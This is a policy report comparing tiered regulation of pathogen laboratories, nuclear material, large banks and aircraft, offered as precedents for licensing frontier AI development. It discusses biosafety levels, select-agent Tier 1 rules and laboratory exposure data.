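# Regulatory tiers in biosafety, nuclear safeguards, banking and aviation as precedents for licensing frontier AI

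## How tiered regulation works

Tiered regulation sorts hazardous things or activities into ranked classes, called tiers, and attaches stricter duties to each higher class. Governments use it for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, for nuclear material and reactors, for very large banks and for aircraft. A laboratory that grows harmless yeast can work on an open bench, while one that grows Ebola virus needs sealed rooms with their own ventilation. In 2023, researchers and US senators proposed licences for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some of the researchers cited these older systems as precedents.

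### Why regulators use tiers

Without tiers, a regulator can write one rule for everybody or judge each case separately. A single rule has to cover very unequal hazards. A rule strict enough for a plutonium store would force a university laboratory that keeps a few milligrams for research to close, while one the laboratory could meet would leave the store with too few guards.

Judging each case separately gives a closer fit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and publishes safety standards, describes one method in *Application of a Graded Approach in Regulating Nuclear Installations* (2021). The regulator identifies the decision it has to make, lists the relevant factors, ranks them by their importance for safety and combines them, usually by expert judgement. For a reactor, the factors include its power, the amount and enrichment of its fuel, the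 quality of its containment, how well proven the technology is and how close people live. This takes expert time for every plant, and the IAEA acknowledges that experts from different backgrounds are likely to disagree. Applicants also cannot easily predict the decision.

In a tiered system, the regulator makes most of its judgments once, when it defines the classes, and afterwards mainly has to assign each case to a class. A firm planning a new plant can look up which duties will apply, and two officials assessing the same plant should put it in the same class.

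Both methods follow a principle called the graded approach, which holds that the strictness of control should be proportional to the hazard. The IAEA's formal definition ties strictness to both the likelihood and the possible consequences of losing control. Many tier systems use only one of these factors. The scores that rank big banks and the grades for aircraft software, for example, measure how bad a failure would be but not how likely it is.

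The principle applies to the regulator's effort as well as the operator's costs. IAEA safety standards require national regulators to allocate their resources in line with the radiation risk. A regulator may exempt the lowest-risk activities from some or all control. For the highest-risk activities, it may examine a proposal in detail before giving permission and continue to examine the facility afterwards. When there are few inspectors, time spent on trivial hazards leaves less for serious ones. Low-risk operators also have less paperwork, though the IAEA insists that grading requirements by risk does not excuse an unsound safety analysis.

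IAEA teams that reviewed national nuclear regulators found that countries understood the graded approach differently, and most of the reviews included recommendations or suggestions about it.

### The five working parts

Any tier system has five parts: an assignment variable, boundaries, duties for each tier, a check on compliance and a procedure for revision.

The **assignment variable** is the property that decides the tier. It can be a measurement, such as kilograms of plutonium, or a judgement, such as the severity of the worst failure a piece of aircraft software could cause. A measurement is easy to verify and hard to dispute, but it is usually a proxy for the hazard and can fail to reflect it. A judgement can follow the hazard more closely, but the person making it may work for the regulated organisation.

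**Boundaries** are the values at which one tier ends and the next begins. The lowest is often an exemption level, below which some or all of the rules do not apply. An operator may cross a boundary, unlike a limit, as long as it takes on the duties of the tier it enters.

Those duties apply all at once, which produces a cliff effect, where a very small move across a boundary causes a large jump in duties or costs. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) calls the relation between an input and an output smooth when a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, and compares a smooth relation to a dimmer switch. A tier system is more like a switch with three or four settings.

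The jump in compliance costs at a tier boundary depends largely on fixed costs. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) models a rule that applies only to firms above a certain output, where compliance costs a fixed sum plus an amount for each unit produced. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose firms making up to 100 units are exempt, and compliance costs other firms a fixed 50 plus 1 per unit. A firm that makes 100 units pays nothing, and a firm that makes 101 pays 151. If the unit cost applied only to output above the boundary, the second firm would still pay 51, because fixed costs such as a compliance officer or a containment room are the same however little the firm exceeds the boundary.

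Fixed costs are also the usual argument for exempting small firms, which spread them over fewer units. But an exemption gives firms a reason to stay small, and some stay just below the threshold, which economists call bunching. This may not leave society worse off, because regulated production still does some harm in Kaplow's model. If a regulated firm makes 150 units that each do 0.8 of harm, the total harm is 120. If it shrinks to 100 units to escape the rule, and the harm per unit rises to 1.0, the total falls to 100. Society also saves the compliance costs, and the only loss is the value of the forgone output. The incentive to shrink can therefore be too weak as well as too strong, and higher compliance costs do not always justify a higher exemption.

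The **duties** usually build on one another from tier to tier. For example, the IAEA's scheme for guarding nuclear material requires a protected area with a physical barrier for the two highest categories, and an additional inner area within it for the highest. Duties can be prescriptive, fixing what the operator must build or do, or performance-based, fixing a result and letting the operator choose how to achieve it. According to the IAEA, grading matters more for prescriptive rules, because a performance target already lets operators match their measures to the hazard. The regulator's own work can also vary by tier. An IAEA leaflet on the graded approach lists the form and duration of the permission, the depth of the review, the frequency of inspections and the response to violations.

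**Checking compliance** means establishing whether the operator is in the right tier and whether it performs that tier's duties. Regulators rely on the operator's documents and reports, on audits and on their own inspections, and they need to be able to penalize violations. Checking the tier is easy to neglect where operators classify themselves.

Finally, a **procedure for revision** sets out who may move a boundary or change a duty, on what evidence and how quickly. Accidents and operating experience often prompt revisions. New regulations can take years in some countries, and the IAEA notes that regulators may have to issue guidance or orders in the meantime. Some systems avoid part of the delay by indexing, where a boundary moves by an automatic rule.

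### Licences, registrations, certificates and guidelines

A regulator can stop an activity before it starts only if the law forbids the activity until someone has given permission. The name on the document does not reliably show whether the law requires that permission.

The IAEA's 2022 glossary of nuclear safety and security terms defines authorization broadly, as written permission from a government body to conduct specified activities. A licence is a legal document that grants this permission, normally for the operation of a whole facility or activity, though the operator may still need further approvals for particular steps. Registration is a form of authorization for low or moderate risks. The operator submits a safety assessment, but the requirements are less severe than for a licence. Registration suits equipment that is safe mainly by design, is simple to operate and has had few problems.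 A January 2026 draft IAEA guide on licensing nuclear installations keeps the broad definition of authorization and includes licences, certificates and registrations as possible forms.

In this usage, a regulator can block an activity by refusing a licence or a registration. Elsewhere, registration can be far weaker and may be only a list from which the authorities learn who is doing what. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, an older study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes an Illinois statute that let anyone practise physical therapy but allowed only people on the register to call themselves registered physical therapists.

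A certificate records a finding that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. It has legal force when a separate rule requires it. Aviation law, for example, forbids an airline to carry passengers in an aircraft without a certificate of airworthiness, so refusing one keeps the aircraft on the ground. A company that fails to earn a voluntary quality certificate may lose customers, but it can keep operating.

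A guideline is advice, and nobody can stop an activity based on advice alone. But a guideline can become binding when a legislature, funding agency or licensing authority requires compliance. The US system of biosafety levels, four sets of laboratory practices and building features, works largely this way.

### National regulators and international bodies

The power to refuse permission nearly always belongs to a national government or a regulator created by national law. Such a regulator can inspect a site, fine its operator and withdraw a licence. International bodies mostly write standards, inspect or grade, and depend on governments to license and penalise operators.

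In banking, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the standards. Under its charter, it has no formal supranational authority and its decisions lack legal force. It relies on its members' commitments to put the standards into their own rules. Aviation has a comparable arrangement under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. According to ICAO, state authorities have sovereign responsibility for interpreting and implementing its standards. ICAO also conducts audits, but it is not a global regulator, according to UNRIC's *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*.

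The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards and runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to verify that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. The safety standards are mostly recommendations that national regulators adopt or adapt, while the safeguards rest on agreements that bind the states that have signed them. Even under those agreements, the IAEA reports what it finds but does not license reactors or shut them down.

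### The systems side by side

The table below compares ten systems, two of which fit the idea of a tier only loosely. A significant quantity is a single reference amount for each kind of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which the IAEA considers that an explosive could not be excluded. Safeguards planned for a state as a whole vary in intensity but have no fixed classes. In the banking rows, a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) is one whose failure could damage the world financial system, and a bucket is a range of scores with the same extra capital requirement.

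| System | Classified object | Assignment variable | Number of tiers | Who assigns | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels (US) | Laboratory work with an organism | Judged risk of the organism and the procedures | 4 | The laboratory's own institution | Guidance, unless a law or funding condition adopts it |
| Select agents (US) | Organism or toxin | Judged danger to health, agriculture and security | 2: listed agents and the stricter Tier 1 | Federal health and agriculture departments | Yes |
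| Nuclear material categories | Material | Element, enrichment, irradiation and mass | 3 | National regulators, following an international table | Yes, through national law and a treaty |
| Significant quantities | Material | Mass of each kind of material | One value per material | IAEA | A planning yardstick for inspections under binding agreements |
| State-level safeguards | State | Type of agreement and evaluation of the state's nuclear activities | No fixed number | IAEA | Yes, within the state's agreement |
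| Reactor licences (US) | Facility | Purpose: commercial, or research and medical | 2 main classes | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes |
| G-SIB buckets | Institution | Score for size, links to other banks, complexity and similar traits | 5 | Financial Stability Board, with the Basel Committee and national authorities | Only once national rules adopt it |
| Grades for national banking rules | A jurisdiction's rules | Distance from the Basel standards | 4 | Assessors from other members | No |
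| Certification levels for small aeroplanes (US) | Product | Maximum number of passenger seats | 4 | Federal Aviation Administration | Yes |
| Design assurance levels | Aircraft software or electronic hardware | Severity of the worst effect of failure | 5 | Manufacturer, with the regulator's agreement | An industry standard that regulators accept in certification |

### Training a frontier AI model, and why licensing came up

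*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes three stages in developing a frontier model: assembling the hardware, training and deployment. The hardware is a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, which the developer owns or rents from a cloud company. Training starts with a network whose internal numbers, called weights, are random, so the model can do nothing useful at first. The developer feeds it huge amounts of text and other data. In the basic procedure, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of tokens, the model acquires broad abilities, such as writing software or solving mathematical problems. Further rounds of training then reward useful answers and success on tasks.

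Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation for the basic stage is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some proposals use training compute as an assignment variable. To deploy the model, the developer either gives users access through a website or programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download and modify.

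The argument for licensing is that harm may be hard to repair. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice. Developers find it difficult to prevent misuse once many people have access to a model. Models can also spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation, beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards. A licence lets a regulator demand evidence of safety beforehand, whereas fines and lawsuits come after the harm.

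A regulator could require a licence at any of the three stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer that model to customers. A regulator could also license only deployment, but make the licence depend on how the developer had trained and protected the model. Smith objects to looking at deployment alone because somebody could steal a model from an insecure cluster before release. Anderljung and colleagues add that companies use models internally before any public launch, and that some models may never be launched publicly.

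They would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appear inadequate, and they warn that badly timed or excessive rules could burden newcomers and slow safety research. Permission to develop a product is less common in other industries than permission to sell or operate it. Their two examples of development permission are US experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and the US select agent programme, under which most holders of listed pathogens and toxins must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

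## Laboratory biosafety levels

The select agent programme supplements an older and looser system, the four biosafety levels. They run from BSL-1, for harmless microbes, to BSL-4, for organisms such as the Lassa fever virus. Many countries use the same four levels or similar ones, and the AI company Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after the biosafety levels.

### From Asilomar to the BMBL

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether the resulting bacteria could cause disease or upset an ecosystem. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of the experiments, and in February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift the pause.

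Participants in the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Minimal-risk work needed only the standard practices of a clinical laboratory, while high-risk work needed airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. The participants also wanted some experiments deferred, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

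They admitted that they had little evidence for these boundaries. Estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and the assignments were interim and might be raised or lowered with experience. DNA from mammals and birds, for example, went into the moderate class because it seemed more likely than other animal DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Researchers could also offset risk by using weakened bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory, which could justify a less elaborate room if the bacteria were well tested.

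The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into its Guidelines of June 1976, which set four levels of physical containment, called P1 to P4. The drafters stopped at four partly because they thought nobody could yet assess the hazards accurately enough to justify a finer scale. Four levels also matched a government booklet that had sorted disease-causing organisms into four classes of hazard since 1969.

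In 1984 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) extended the scheme to infectious organisms in general, in the first edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL). Its four biosafety levels parallel P1 to P4. The manual has changed slowly since then. According to *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a set of slides by Potts, an NIH official, the previous revision dated from 2009 and work on the sixth edition began in mid-2015. That edition came out in 2020.

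### What the drafters knew about infections

The evidence available for the 1984 manual included many counts of laboratory infections but very few infection rates. The National Research Council's *Biosafety in the Laboratory* (1989) reprints the manual's review of that evidence. The main source was a series of surveys by the microbiologists Sulkin and Pike, who sent a questionnaire to 5,000 laboratories and in 1951 reported 1,342 infections. Only a third of these had appeared in the scientific literature, and about 3% of the infected people had died. By 1976 the running total was 3,921 infections.

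Fewer than a fifth of those cases followed a known accident. In most of the others, the only established fact was that the person had worked with the organism. The drafters considered it plausible but unconfirmed that these workers had inhaled an aerosol, a mist of particles small enough to float in the air.

In two smaller studies that measured rates, staff in Danish clinical chemistry laboratories caught hepatitis seven times as often as the general population, and medical laboratory workers in England had five times the usual risk of tuberculosis. Neither study compared laboratories that took different precautions. The evidence therefore showed that laboratory work was dangerous and suggested that aerosols spread infection, but it could not show where one level should end and the next begin. The drafters set those boundaries by judgement, though they used the evidence about aerosols when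 they based the boundary between BSL-2 and BSL-3 largely on whether people could realistically catch the organism through the air.

Laboratory infections seemed to pose much less danger to outsiders than to staff. CDC recorded 109 infections among its own laboratory staff between 1947 and 1973, and none spread to family or community contacts. There were exceptions elsewhere, including three secondary cases of smallpox after laboratory outbreaks in England in 1973 and 1978.

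### What each level adds

The table describes the levels in general terms, with example organisms from the 1984 edition. Each level includes the precautions of the one below. A safety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that keeps aerosols away from the worker and filters the air it releases.

| Level | Example organism | Practices | Safety equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium | Daily cleaning of surfaces, hand washing, no food, no pipetting by mouth | Nothing special beyond laboratory coats | Ordinary room with a sink and easily cleaned surfaces |
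| BSL-2 | Hepatitis B virus, salmonella | Staff trained to handle pathogens, limited entry during work | Gloves, and a safety cabinet for procedures likely to create aerosols | Ordinary laboratory with access to a steriliser |
| BSL-3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Strict control of entry | Safety cabinets for all open work with the organism | Separate zone behind double doors, with air flowing inwards |
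| BSL-4 | Lassa fever virus | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Gas-tight cabinets or air-supplied suits | Separate building or sealed area, with airlocks and treatment of exhaust air and waste |

The largest jump in requirements is between BSL-2 and BSL-3. Conventional buildings can house BSL-1 and BSL-2 laboratories, but BSL-3 requires a specialised ventilation system and a controlled access zone. A slightly higher estimate of an organism's risk can therefore mean that a laboratory needs construction work before an experiment can start.

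### How a laboratory arrives at a level

People often confuse biosafety levels with risk groups, which also run from 1 to 4. A risk group describes an organism, and a biosafety level describes work with it. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, give the usual definitions:

- Risk group 1 organisms do not cause disease in healthy adults.
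- Risk group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable or preventable.
- Risk group 3 organisms cause serious or lethal disease, for which treatment or prevention may exist. The risk is high for the individual and low for the community.
- Risk group 4 organisms cause serious or lethal disease, usually without treatment or prevention, and the risk is high for both.

Since treatment counts, a new vaccine could in principle move an organism down a group even though the organism itself had not changed.

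According to safety guidance from the University of Illinois, risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to" biosafety levels. For example, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, put the COVID-19 virus in Hazard Group 3 in *The Approved List of biological agents* (2021). Hazard groups are the British equivalent of risk groups. However, the accompanying guidance allowed laboratories to do certain types of work with the virus at Containment Level 2.

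Under the BMBL, a laboratory director assigns a biosafety level by first considering the agent. The tuberculosis bacterium, for example, causes serious disease and spreads through the air, so the manual's starting point is BSL-3. The director can depart from that level given specific information about the strain, such as unusual drug resistance.

The risk assessment next considers the **procedure**. Stony Brook University's risk assessment steps for researchers single out work that produces aerosols, uses needles or animals, or involves large or concentrated volumes. A hospital laboratory does not know what is in a sputum sample when it arrives, but the 1984 drafters considered BSL-2 safe for the first processing of nearly all clinical specimens. If the doctor's request suggests an airborne organism, the technician should open the sample in a safety cabinet. Growing the bacteria in culture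 produces far more of them, so that work belongs at BSL-3.

The director then assesses the staff. Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups* lists their ability to handle the organism safely, recognise hazards and cope with an emergency. Inexperienced staff may need more training or extra precautions before the work starts. Local conditions matter too, including the state of the safety equipment and whether the disease already circulates nearby. The 1984 definitions associate BSL-2 with organisms already present in the community and BSL-4 with "exotic" ones.

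The sputum sample might therefore be handled at BSL-2 with a biosafety cabinet, and the culture at BSL-3. The BMBL strongly recommends that a biosafety professional and the institution's biosafety committee review the choice, and that the laboratory revisit it when procedures or equipment change. The system relies on the competence and candour of people who may all work for the same institution, and two careful directors could choose different levels.

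### Guidance in the United States, licences in Canada

The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes it as an advisory document that "is not intended to be a regulatory document", but acknowledges that some people use it as one.

The BMBL, like other guidelines, binds only where another rule requires compliance. Conditions attached to research grants made the NIH Guidelines binding. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reported that other federal agencies supporting recombinant DNA research had adopted them and that most industries had decided to comply voluntarily. State rules can also require compliance. Training material from the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, lists the BMBL alongside the select agent regulations, a federal workplace rule on blood-borne pathogens, and state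 laboratory standards consistent with the BMBL.

No federal law requires a licence simply to run a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, so a company that spends its own money and avoids select agents can open a BSL-3 laboratory without a federal biosafety licence.

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires every facility that handles organisms of risk group 2 or above to hold a licence and report incidents to the Public Health Agency of Canada. Risk group 1 is exempt. The containment level still depends on the work done with the organism. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, counted 1,052 active licences, of which 975 were for risk group 2, 71 for risk group 3 and two for risk group 4. The remaining four covered organisms that Canada treats as security-sensitive.

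### How many laboratories there are, and who oversees them

No comprehensive international register of high-containment laboratories exists, and published totals differ widely. Garbuglia and colleagues found three recent figures for BSL-4 laboratories: 110 in 34 countries, 69 in 27 countries from a 2023 report by the Global Biolabs project, and 43 worldwide from the World Health Organization (WHO). The Global Biolabs figure includes laboratories still under construction, which explains some of its difference from the WHO figure but not why it is lower than 110. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives a count of 38, based on data collected in 2010 and 2011. The number has probably grown since then, but the counts are too inconsistent to show how fast.

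Counts of BSL-4 laboratories in the United States have also differed. In 2008 the Federation of American Scientists counted 12, three of them under construction, while the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported five.

BSL-3 laboratories are far more common. A survey cited by Garbuglia and colleagues found 3,515 in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. Oversight varies widely between countries. Of 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory, 32 had no biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training. When Global Biolabs scored countries on biosafety, Australia and Canada came close to the maximum and Saudi Arabia received one point.

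### Why the WHO gave up fixed levels

Many countries base their national policy on the WHO's biosafety manual. Earlier editions used the four levels, but the *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) replaces them with three sets of measures. Core requirements apply to all work with biological agents, even where the risk is minimal. Heightened control measures apply when a risk assessment shows that the core requirements cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Maximum containment measures are the strictest set.

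The reduction from four sets of measures to three matters less than the change in how laboratories use them. A biosafety level requires a laboratory to adopt a whole set of measures together, whereas a laboratory following the new manual can choose the heightened measures its work calls for. For example, it might add a safety cabinet without rebuilding its ventilation.

The WHO (2021) said it made the change partly because many laboratories had come to treat the risk group and the biosafety level as the same thing, ignoring what they were doing with the organism. Technology had also changed. Many diagnostic laboratories now detect a pathogen's genetic material with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) and no longer need to take the much greater risk of growing the organism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people ran rapid tests outside laboratories, while laboratories isolated live virus under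 heightened controls. A single level for "work with the COVID-19 virus" would have been too strict for rapid tests or too lax for isolating the virus. The WHO also argued that flexibility lets laboratories make better use of limited money.

The argument against flexibility is that it makes standards harder to compare and enforce. Garbuglia and colleagues complain that countries already recommend different levels for the same dangerous pathogens, and that there are no common minimum requirements worldwide for laboratory buildings. They want more standardisation and an independent international auditing body. An inspector can check fairly quickly whether air flows into a room, but needs much more expertise to decide whether a laboratory was right to do without that airflow.

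Both arguments are strongest in poor countries. A hospital that cannot afford to maintain a BSL-3 laboratory may have to stop testing or ignore the standard, and the WHO's approach gives it a better option. But in countries without biosafety rules or mandatory training, a laboratory is also least likely to have someone qualified to make the assessment, or a regulator to check it.

### Do infections fall as the level rises?

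A fair test of the precautions at each level would divide infections by the hours people worked there, and compare similar organisms and procedures. None of the main datasets allows this. Higher levels also house more dangerous organisms, so infection rates alone would not separate the effect of the precautions from the effect of the pathogens.

Canada has some of the best data on laboratory exposures because reporting is compulsory. In 2024 its laboratories reported 71 confirmed exposures, meaning incidents in which people touched or came close to an organism, whether or not they fell ill. Of the 75 identified organisms and toxins involved, 48 belonged to risk group 2 and 27 to risk group 3. Per licence, risk group 3 looks nearly eight times worse.

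That comparison is misleading. Tran and colleagues found that exposures often happened when staff handled cultures on an open bench without knowing that they contained a higher-risk pathogen. People may therefore have been exposed to risk group 3 organisms in laboratories working at level 2, and the figures may partly reflect mismatches between organisms and precautions. No exposure involved risk group 4, but there were only two licences for that group, too few to support much of a conclusion.

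Few exposures lead to illness. Of the 1,058 people exposed in Canada between 2016 and 2024, 36 (3.4%) had a confirmed or suspected infection or showed signs of one in a blood test, according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026). Inhalation accounted for 663 of the exposures but only six of the infections. Ingestion accounted for 12 exposures and seven infections, probably in part because people seldom notice that they have swallowed a microbe until they fall ill. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infection, six of them involving *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. Laboratories commonly handle these bacteria at level 2, the level of most licensed facilities.

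The Canadian figures do not show a steady improvement under licensing either. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, reported 9.4 exposure incidents per 100 licences in 2018 and 3.7 in 2022. The rate rose to 6.8 in 2024. Better reporting may explain part of that rise, since the agency had been teaching laboratories what to report. A licence can also cover a handful of workers or a large hospital department, and the agency does not collect staff numbers.

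The evidence is thinner elsewhere. American laboratories sent 639 reports of possible releases to the CDC between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. The reports concern select agents and omit most of the routine BSL-2 work needed for comparison. Reviews of published cases cover more countries but depend on which cases someone chose to write up, and many reports omit the biosafety level. A table of Asia-Pacific cases in *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* has 14 entries for 2001 to 2016, only three of which give the level.

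Case reports show that accidents happen at the top biosafety levels. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the virus infected workers in BSL-3 laboratories in Singapore and China and in a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan. Investigators of the Singapore case found that SARS virus had contaminated a West Nile virus sample, and they criticised the laboratory's training and record-keeping. A worldwide review of 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, which Garbuglia and colleagues summarise, attributed 69% to procedural errors by staff. Much of the extra cost of BSL-3 and BSL-4 goes into the building, which can limit the consequences of a mistake but does little to prevent one. Buildings can also fail, as in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a high-containment site in Britain through a damaged wastewater pipe.

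## Tier 1 registration of dangerous pathogens

Biosafety levels mainly guard against accidents. The Federal Select Agent Program, whose rules are binding under federal law, also tries to keep dangerous microbes away from people who would use them as weapons. It requires registration and inspections, and it places the listed organisms and toxins that seem most open to misuse in a stricter class, Tier 1.

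### How the programme works

Congress set up the programme in 1996 and at first regulated only transfers between laboratories. After somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and senators in the autumn of 2001, new laws extended control to possession and use. CDC now regulates agents that threaten people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, regulates those that threaten livestock and crops. They share responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals, such as the anthrax bacterium.

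In the Federal Register (2024), CDC explained how it chooses human pathogens for the list. By law, it must consider an agent's effect on health, how contagious it is, whether treatments and vaccines work, and anything else the health secretary thinks appropriate. CDC breaks these down into more than a dozen factors, including the fatality rate, stability in air, ease of production and ease of genetic modification.

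Most entries name an organism without setting a minimum quantity, so any amount counts. For toxins, small amounts are exempt. In the same rule, CDC doubled the exempt amount of conotoxins from 100 to 200 milligrams. The Department of Homeland Security had modelled attacks with various toxins and found conotoxins about as lethal as others with much higher limits.

To register, a laboratory tells the agency which agents it will hold, where and for what work, and appoints an official responsible for compliance. The FBI carries out a security risk assessment on each person who will have access, searching criminal, immigration and other records for anything that legally bars them, such as a felony conviction. The laboratory must report any theft, loss or release. A diagnostic laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample is exempt if it secures, destroys and reports the sample.

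### Why a top tier was added

The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that a government scientist, Bruce Ivins, had probably sent them, according to *Panel calls for refining, paring select-agent list*, a report by the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP. Ivins worked on anthrax at an Army laboratory in Maryland and died in 2008, before prosecutors brought charges. A National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from.

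If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker already had permission to handle anthrax. Locks and criminal record checks do little to stop someone with authorized access and no convictions.

In July 2010 President Obama ordered the health and agriculture departments to designate a Tier 1 within the list for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. The White House's *Executive Order 13546* (2010) also required them to balance security against the burden on legitimate research and to consider shortening the list as a whole.

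APHIS (2012) describes how experts applied this test. To judge how much damage an attack could do, they considered illness and deaths, contagiousness, the dose needed to infect, available countermeasures and economic impact. They then judged the risk of misuse, partly by whether anyone had weaponized the agent or was known to be interested in doing so. An advisory panel created by the order proposed 11 agents for Tier 1, including anthrax, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease. The 2012 rules put these three in the new tier, which included no plant diseases.

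Because the rules emphasize misuse, a pathogen can stay listed even if it is unlikely to spread naturally on American farms. One commenter asked APHIS to remove *Xanthomonas oryzae*, a bacterium that attacks rice, arguing that American weather and planting methods would stop it spreading. APHIS replied that natural spread was not the issue and kept the bacterium on the ordinary list because people had modified it as a weapon in the past.

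Tier 1 mainly adds duties concerning personnel and security. A laboratory must assess whether people are suitable before giving them access, and keep monitoring them afterwards. Staff are expected to report worrying behaviour by colleagues as well as their own problems. The laboratory must also have extra physical barriers, intrusion detection, a planned response to alarms and protection for computer systems. APHIS deliberately kept the rules general so that a small university laboratory and a large federal one could meet them in different ways.

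### The 2025 revision

The law requires a review of the list every two years, but the latest completed revision took nearly five. CDC asked for comments in March 2020, an advisory committee of government experts met seven times that year, and CDC published its proposal in January 2024. The changes took effect on January 16, 2025. CDC can act faster, as it did in November 2021, when it listed certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses. It published its final rule on them in 2023.

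Five agents left the select agent list in 2025. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mostly infect livestock and can cause a flu-like illness in people. The other two were African horse sickness virus and an organism that causes a crop disease. CDC removed *Brucella* because few patients die, antibiotics work and people rarely infect one another. Some commenters on the earlier consultation objected that *Brucella* infects laboratory staff unusually often. In *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), CDC agreed that a small dose can infect, but did not think this justified keeping *Brucella* on the list. The manual of biosafety levels still recommends BSL-3 precautions for *Brucella*, so an organism can be a serious hazard to laboratory workers without being a select agent.

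CDC moved Nipah virus, which kills an estimated 40 to 100% of the people it infects, up to Tier 1. Nine of the ten commenters opposed this, and eight of them thought CDC had not justified singling out Nipah from the other listed pathogens in risk group 4. CDC cited the virus's fatality rate, spread between people, low infectious dose and lasting neurological effects. These are good reasons to fear the disease, but CDC did not compare Nipah with the other viruses or explain why anyone would be especially likely to misuse it.

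CDC also proposed to remove the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1 while leaving the toxin itself there. Nine of 14 comments supported the change. CDC agreed that the bacteria did not meet the Tier 1 standard, but kept them in the tier because the split would have been hard to apply. Since the bacteria can make the toxin, a laboratory would have had to work out which stages of an experiment needed Tier 1 staff and practices, and inspectors would have found compliance harder to judge.

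### What the rules cost research

Supporters of removing *Brucella* complained that the rules discouraged scientists from entering the field and held back better vaccines and tests for livestock, but these supporters had an interest in the outcome. APHIS had little better evidence in 2012, when it admitted that it lacked information on what individual sites would have to change and spend, though many already had some of the required measures.

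The best-known attempt to measure the effect is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010). The study counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, using the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* as a comparison. Research grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions. But authors left the field faster than in the comparison group, and the research funding spent per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold.

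I would not read that increase as the price of regulation alone.

Federal money for biodefence rose sharply after 2001, and some of it went into buildings and equipment that would not lead to papers for years. The study also predates Tier 1, so it cannot measure the burden of the extra duties.

### What the compliance figures show

The latest full annual report covers 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program gives these figures:

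| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered entities | 230 |
| Share registered for Tier 1 agents | 52% |
| Inspections | 196 |
| People with an active security risk assessment | 8,902 |
| People denied access | 18 |
| Reports of a release | 273 |
| Reports of a loss | 9 |
| Reports of a theft | 0 |
| Entities in a corrective action plan | 2 |
| Suspended or revoked registrations | 0 |

For 2025 the programme has published figures on its inspection paperwork: 164 final reports, which took an average of 19 business days to issue.

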